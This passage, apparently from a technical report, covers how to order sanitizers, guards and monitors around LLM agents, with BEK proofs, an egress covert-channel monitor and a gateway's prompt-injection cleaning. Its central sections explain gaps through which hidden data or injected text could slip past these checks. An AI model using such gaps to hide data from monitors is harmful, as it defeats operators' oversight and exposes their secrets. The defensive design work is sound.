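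Once repaired, the four defences together used 4.5% more tokens, the sum of the 1.5% and 3.0% that the two model-based defences added separately. They caused no detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. Some of the damage also did not show up in accuracy. Used alone, the reranker withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of the questions, and a review of 50 of its decisions found only 2 justified.

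The study included no attacks, so it does not show whether four defences protect an agent better than one. The defences also blocked too little text to reveal much about how they interact.

A working safeguard can hide a fault elsewhere. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) ran an automated scanner against small simulated chatbots. The scanner reported nine leaks of sensitive information on an unprotected chatbot and none on one that had only budget controls, such as a limit on requests per second.

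The second chatbot had no protection against leaks. The limit had cut off the scanner's requests before the leak could occur. If the operator later relaxed the limit, perhaps for paying customers, the leak would be possible again. Before removing a filter, a team therefore has to retest for problems that the filter was never meant to solve.

### Running checks in sequence or in parallel

Every added check also takes time. Three checks that need 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds take 600 milliseconds in sequence but about 300 in parallel, because the total depends on the slowest check. Running them in sequence can save computation, since a message blocked by the first check can skip the others. But if 98% of messages are harmless, nearly all messages go through every check anyway.

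The choice of guard can matter more than the number. In Luo and Han's tests, a chain with two input guards and two output guards added 0.48 seconds to the average answer and reduced attack success by 94.6%. Adding the safety reminder and a third output guard, which reasons before giving its verdict, increased the reduction to 97.4% and the delay to 2.16 seconds. Almost all of the extra delay came from the reasoning guard.

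NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends running checks (which NVIDIA calls "rails") in parallel when they are independent, especially when they mostly wait for outside services. It warns that steps that change the input can give wrong results in parallel, and recommends running them in sequence. If two such steps do not commute, the result depends on which finishes first, so the same message could produce different results from one run to the next.

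Developers can save more time by starting the target model before the input checks finish. NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* describes an experimental version of this. If a check finds the request unsafe, the software cancels or discards the answer and the user receives only a refusal. In NVIDIA's example, 2% of requests are unsafe, so the other 98% get faster answers and the operator pays for the discarded text of the 2%. The option does not work for answers that appear word by word, presumably because the software can't take back words the user has already read.

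Discarding a model's answer does not undo actions the model has already taken. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs input checks alongside the model by default, and OpenAI warns in the documentation that the model may already have run tools when a check triggers. If one of those tools cancelled a customer's order, blocking the answer would not restore it. OpenAI advises finishing the checks before starting the agent when an early start would be too costly or risky, and running them in parallel when speed matters more. Developers can also require a person's approval before the agent takes a sensitive action.

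Developers can get much of the time saving without these risks by running the sanitizers in sequence, then running the guards in parallel on the sanitized text, and holding back every tool call until all the guards have approved. Any guard that needs the raw text would have to run separately. The others would all get the same input, so the joint-failure formula would apply to them again, and developers could measure how often they fail together on the text that the target model receives.

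## How can an order of steps be designed, proved and tested?

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards in only one order. For simple sanitizers, a program can prove, for all possible inputs, whether the order matters. In 2011, Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues showed how to do this in *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK*. BEK is a small programming language for writing sanitizers that another program can analyse.

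The researchers had found that a large web application often ran the same sanitizers twice, although they were not idempotent, and ran different sanitizers in varying orders. The order can decide whether a page is safe. Google's CTemplate library had one sanitizer that escaped text for JavaScript and another for HTML. Running the JavaScript sanitizer first let through certain cross-site scripting attacks that the opposite order stopped.

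### How a program can compare two sanitizers

BEK translates each sanitizer into a symbolic finite transducer. A transducer is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads text one character at a time. For each character, it follows a rule that determines what to output and which state to enter next. "Symbolic" means that a rule's condition is a formula, such as "the character is a letter", rather than a specific character. Without formulas, a machine for 16-bit characters could need 65,536 times as many rules.

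A BEK program's states act as its memory. For example, one program puts a backslash before every quotation mark that doesn't already have one. It needs two states to track whether the previous character was an unescaped backslash. The program is idempotent because every quotation mark is already escaped after the first run.

BEK can combine two transducers, A and B, into a single transducer, A∘B, that runs A and then B. Testing whether A is idempotent then means comparing A∘A with A, and testing whether A and B commute means comparing A∘B with B∘A.

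Both tests check whether two machines are equivalent, meaning that they give the same output on every input. BEK does this with a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula. The solver searches for an input on which the two machines differ and returns any it finds to the developer as a counterexample. If none exists, the machines are equivalent for texts of any length.

### Escaping ampersands and angle brackets

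Suppose a web page should display "a < b & c". Both symbols have special meanings in HTML, so step A rewrites every ampersand as `&amp;` and step B rewrites every left angle bracket as `&lt;`.

| Order | After the first step | After the second step | What the browser displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | `a < b &amp; c` | `a &lt; b &amp; c` | `a < b & c` |
| B, then A | `a &lt; b & c` | `a &amp;lt; b &amp; c` | `a &lt; b & c` |

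In the second order, step A escapes an ampersand that step B has just written. The result is harmless but garbled.

Each step is a transducer with a single state, and so are the merged machines:

| Character read | Output of A∘B | Output of B∘A |
|---|---|---|
| & | `&amp;` | `&amp;` |
| < | `&lt;` | `&amp;lt;` |
| any other | unchanged | unchanged |

The machines produce different outputs for "<", so the solver would return that character as a counterexample. The same method shows that B is idempotent, because its output contains no angle bracket to escape, and that A is not, because running it again escapes the ampersands in its own output.

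Single-state machines treat a character the same way wherever it appears, so two of them are equivalent if they agree on every character. A developer without BEK can prove that two such steps commute by running both orders on each of Unicode's roughly 1.1 million code points. This check doesn't work for steps that depend on neighbouring characters, such as a filter that deletes the word "ham".

A∘B also offers a way to avoid the ordering problem. It handles both symbols in one pass, so a library can provide it as a single function and programmers never have to choose an order.

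### What BEK found in real sanitizers

Hooimeijer and colleagues tested 24 programs for idempotence. All 17 filters from Internet Explorer 8's defence against cross-site scripting passed, but only two of the other seven programs did.

They also compared seven versions of HTMLEncode, a common function that escapes text for web pages. The researchers hired freelancers to write three of them from an English description. None of the seven was idempotent, because all escape ampersands. Only 12 of the 42 ordered pairs (28.6%) commuted.

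That figure overstates how often different versions commute, because all 12 pairs came from four versions that BEK found to be equivalent, and a function always commutes with itself. No two versions that behaved differently commuted. Programmers therefore can't assume that two functions with the same name and purpose are interchangeable.

The Internet Explorer filters did better. The researchers checked all 136 pairs and found only one pair that could change the same text, and both filters changed it in the same way. They concluded that the order of the filters did not matter. However, they compared only the filters' inputs, and a complete proof would also have to show that no filter produces text that another filter would change.

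BEK can also work backwards from a forbidden output to search for an input that produces it. The researchers used this method to test the HTMLEncode versions against known attack strings. None of the versions could produce any of the strings meant for ordinary HTML. Of the strings meant for HTML attributes, six versions blocked 93.5% and one blocked all of them.

On a laptop of the time, BEK checked the Internet Explorer filters in under two seconds and all 42 HTMLEncode pairs in under a minute. But translating the code by hand took several hours for each Internet Explorer filter and about three days for the HTMLEncode versions. A mistake in translation would also make the proof apply to the wrong program. Developers can avoid hand translation for new sanitizers by writing them in BEK, which generates JavaScript or C# code from the program it has analysed.

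### Which steps allow a proof

A bug in the analysis software could still produce a false proof. Kan (2025) reduced this risk in *Certified Symbolic Transducer with Applications in String Solving* by formalizing symbolic transducers in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The main operation takes a transducer and a set of possible inputs and calculates every possible output. Kan used it to build a solver for questions about replacing text, such as substituting "NUM" for a run of digits, as a simple redactor does.

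The solver averaged 0.27 seconds for fixed strings and 0.36 seconds for patterns on 421 standard test problems, and it reached no conclusion on 18. The proof does not cover the components that read the problem and translate its search patterns. The solver also replaces any one match, while the standard operation replaces the first and a redactor normally replaces them all. A developer would have to model that difference before relying on the result.

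Some ordinary sanitizers need more memory than a transducer has. The loop that deletes "ham" until nothing changes is one, because copies can be nested to any depth. Limiting the number of passes solves this, since a fixed number of passes can be combined into one larger transducer. Unicode normalization has a similar problem, because it sorts accents and a letter can carry any number of them. Four of the 21 Internet Explorer filters that the BEK researchers extracted also could not be represented as transducers, because they had to store a list of characters that could grow without limit.

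A solver also cannot analyze neural guards or models that rewrite text, because they have no short list of rules to compare, and a rewriting model may give different output for the same text each time. Developers can therefore prove things only about the deterministic steps at the front of a chain, such as character removal, escaping and redaction by fixed patterns. Such a proof can establish which texts a guard may receive, but not whether the guard will judge them correctly.

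### Sanitizing each text exactly once

In a large program, the same text can reach a sanitizer by several routes, so the order of steps must be correct on every route. In *Towards Fully Automatic Placement of Security Sanitizers and Declassifiers* (2012), Livshits and Chong argued that developers should leave sanitizers out and let a tool insert them. The developer supplies a table listing the right sanitizer for each combination of source and destination. For example, text from a user must be encrypted on its way to cloud storage, and text from cloud storage must be decrypted on its way to the user.

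The tool has to apply the listed sanitizer exactly once and no other. Livshits and Chong chose this rule because sanitizers may not be idempotent and most pairs in the BEK study did not commute. If a destination needs several sanitizers, the table treats the whole sequence as one function, so its internal order is fixed.

Livshits and Chong's simplest method looks for points in the program where all passing data needs the same sanitizer. It worked on only 50% to 93% of the routes in the seven business applications whose routes they could count. A better method also attaches a small tag to a value when the right sanitizer depends on where the value came from, and the tag stays with the value until the program sanitizes it. They proved that this method covers every route if the tool has an accurate map of how data moves through the program.

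Tracking adds overhead, which they estimated by counting the connections that needed extra code. Compared with tracking everything, their method reduced this number by a factor of about 23 in the best case but only 1.4 in the largest application, which had 1.8 million lines of code. They did not measure how much tracking slowed the programs.

Chatbots could use a similar table, since they combine text from users, web pages and stored memories. A tag recording that a web page had already been escaped would stop the chatbot from escaping the page again when retrieving it from memory.

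### An egress monitor with ten stages

Two designs published in May 2026 apply these principles to software for AI agents. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that examines an agent's outgoing messages, or egress. It is designed for cases where someone has manipulated the agent into hiding secret data in ordinary-looking messages, for instance in invisible characters or in the choice between synonyms.

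| Stage | What it does | Changes the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Canonicalizer | removes invisible characters, replaces homoglyphs, and standardizes Unicode, spacing and the order of data fields | yes |
| Taint tracker | blocks passwords, keys and values marked as sensitive | no |
| Entropy scanner | looks for encoded or random-looking text | no |
| Replay sentinel | flags repeated messages with only cosmetic changes | no |
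| Noise injector | evens out spacing and repeated punctuation | yes |
| Semantic scrambler | standardizes synonyms, contractions and active or passive voice | yes |
| LLM scrambler | has a language model rephrase the message | yes |
| Timing scrambler | adds a random delay | no |
| Behavioural invariants | limit the rate and volume of messages | no |
| Cover traffic | sends filler messages, as a separate service | no |

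Metere gives a reason for each part of the order. Canonicalization comes first so that every later stage examines normalized text. The detectors run before the noise injector so they can measure what the message would have carried without the noise. Timing comes last because it depends on the finished message. Lossless changes also come before lossy ones, so the monitor can make the safe changes to every message and the damaging ones only when needed.

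Metere considers canonicalization lossless because it preserves everything a human reader sees. That claim is doubtful for languages such as Persian and Russian, where canonicalization can change or corrupt words.

Another weakness of the order is that the taint tracker looks for credentials before three stages that can rewrite the message, one of them a language model. If the model rephrased a disguised password into a recognisable one, no later stage would check for it. The model could also reintroduce characters that the canonicalizer had removed. Running the taint tracker and the canonicalizer again after the last rewrite would fix both problems. Metere recommends using either the semantic scrambler or the language model, not both.

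To evaluate the monitor, Metere wrote programs that hid random bits in messages and others that tried to recover them. If X is a hidden bit and Y is the recovered one, the information that still gets through is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

The sum covers all combinations of the two bits, and *p* is how often each combination occurs. The result is 1 bit if the receiver always recovers a random hidden bit correctly, and 0 if the recovered bit is unrelated to the hidden one.

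With every tested stage active, the monitor removed 100% of the hidden information. In the default setting it removed 60.2% on average, because only the canonicalizer and the taint tracker could act and the other stages just kept records. It still flagged every test message that carried hidden content.

These results support the individual stages more than their order, because Metere did not test the stages in any other order. The benchmark also left out the rephrasing model because its output varies from run to run. The semantic scrambler, by contrast, is deterministic and, according to Metere, idempotent.

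### An assistant gateway with five cleaning steps

Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, describes a hardened version of OpenClaw for organisations such as banks and hospitals. Before untrusted text enters a prompt, a function cleans it in five steps:

1. Replace control characters with U+FFFD, the replacement character.
2. Remove characters that override the writing direction.
3. Remove zero-width characters.
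4. Put a visible label in front of any line that imitates the start of a system, user or assistant message.
5. Insert a zero-width character before any line of three backticks, which marks the start or end of a code block.

The last step uses zero-width characters, which step 3 removes, to try to stop untrusted text from closing the code block that the gateway has put around it. If another component later strips zero-width characters, as many sanitizers do, the protection disappears.

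Running the whole function twice would not reveal this, because the second run removes the zero-width character and then puts it back, leaving the final text unchanged. The function can therefore be idempotent on this text even though one of its steps would change its output. A visible label, like the one in step 4, would survive later cleaning.

Step 1 may cause another problem. According to the published description, it replaces every ASCII control character except the tab, which includes line breaks. If the code does exactly this, the text becomes one long line, and steps 4 and 5 can no longer find where later lines begin. A test with a two-line message would show whether this happens.

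Metere reports that all 356 of the framework's tests pass in about one second, including 95 that imitate attacks. Testing during development exposed faults, including one that let a line break inside a logged message create a fake log entry. But the tests cover the entire framework, not only its five cleaning steps, and Metere does not report how often those steps stop prompt injection or claim that the framework prevents it completely.

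### Rules for designing a chain

The designs and faults described so far suggest six rules that a team can test:

1. Name one canonical form. The team should specify the Unicode normalization form and which invisible characters it allows in which contexts, so that two steps don't undo each other's work. No cleaning step should change the final text when it runs on that text alone, a test that the gateway's backtick protection would fail.
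2. Decode to a stated limit. For the model's text, the limit is the number of times the sender's software encoded it. A scanner that decodes copies further needs its own limit, and the chain should refuse anything still encoded at that point.
3. Reject what will not stabilize. If cleaning steps can affect one another, the chain should repeat them up to a limit and then refuse the text, as in RFC 8264. Steps that never settle, such as escaping ampersands, have to stay outside this loop.
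4. Check after the last change. In an example of faulty code from OpenSSF, the program searches the raw text and normalizes it only to write the alert, so normalization can't help the search.
5. Pass on exactly the checked text. The chain should not build the model's copy again from the original, as OpenClaw's sanitizer did.
6. Keep the raw input for audit. Only 2 of the 24 programs in the BEK study were reversible, meaning that their input could always be recovered from their output. For most sanitizers, then, the cleaned text isn't enough to reconstruct what arrived.

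Escaping for a web browser is a partial exception to the fourth rule. The browser reverses the escaping when it displays the page, so a guard that runs before escaping checks the same text the user will see. A language model doesn't reliably reverse escaping, so a guard for a model should check the escaped text.

The egress monitor has a mechanism that could enforce the fifth rule. The monitor lets an image or sound file skip cleaning only if a trusted program has signed the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A guard could likewise sign the hash of each text it approves. The program that calls the model would then reject any text whose hash did not match a signed one.

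### Regression tests

A team repeats a regression test after every change to check that old faults have not returned. The simplest one for a chain checks idempotence by comparing the output of one run with that of two. The team should also run each cleaning step separately on the final text, because a single step can still change text that the whole chain leaves unchanged, as in the gateway.

Another test swaps two neighbouring steps and compares the results. A chain of ten steps has nine neighbouring pairs, so this takes nine comparisons, whereas trying every order would take 3,628,800. If a swap changes the output or a guard's verdict, the order of those two steps matters, and the team should record which order is correct and why. To show that all ten steps can run in any order, the team would have to prove that all 45 pairs commute.

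The most direct way to test the fifth rule is to record the text at the guard's input and at the model's input, then compare the two byte by byte. The team has to record the text after the application inserts the message into its prompt template, because joining texts can change their normalization. If the team has access to both tokenizers, it should also compare the text after each tokenizer normalizes it.

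All these tests need inputs that the steps change. A team can choose the few characters that its steps treat specially and generate every short string of them. Six characters give 55,986 strings of up to six characters, few enough to run after every edit. The team should also add to the tests the input behind each fault it repairs.

Harmless texts belong in the collection as well. OpenSSF's corrected code normalizes before it searches for "./", but a dot in its pattern language matches any character, so the code raises an alert for "and/or".

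Two runs of a step that uses a language model may differ even when nothing is wrong, so the team can instead test the step by running it many times and requiring every output to pass the deterministic checks that follow. Adaptive testing of the complete chain is still needed to measure how well a guard resists a determined attacker, because none of these tests measures that.

Metere's gateway runs its tests after every code change and once a week. A weekly run can catch faults that nobody on the team introduced, such as the one a Python upgrade caused at Spotify, but only if the test system installs the same updates as the live one.
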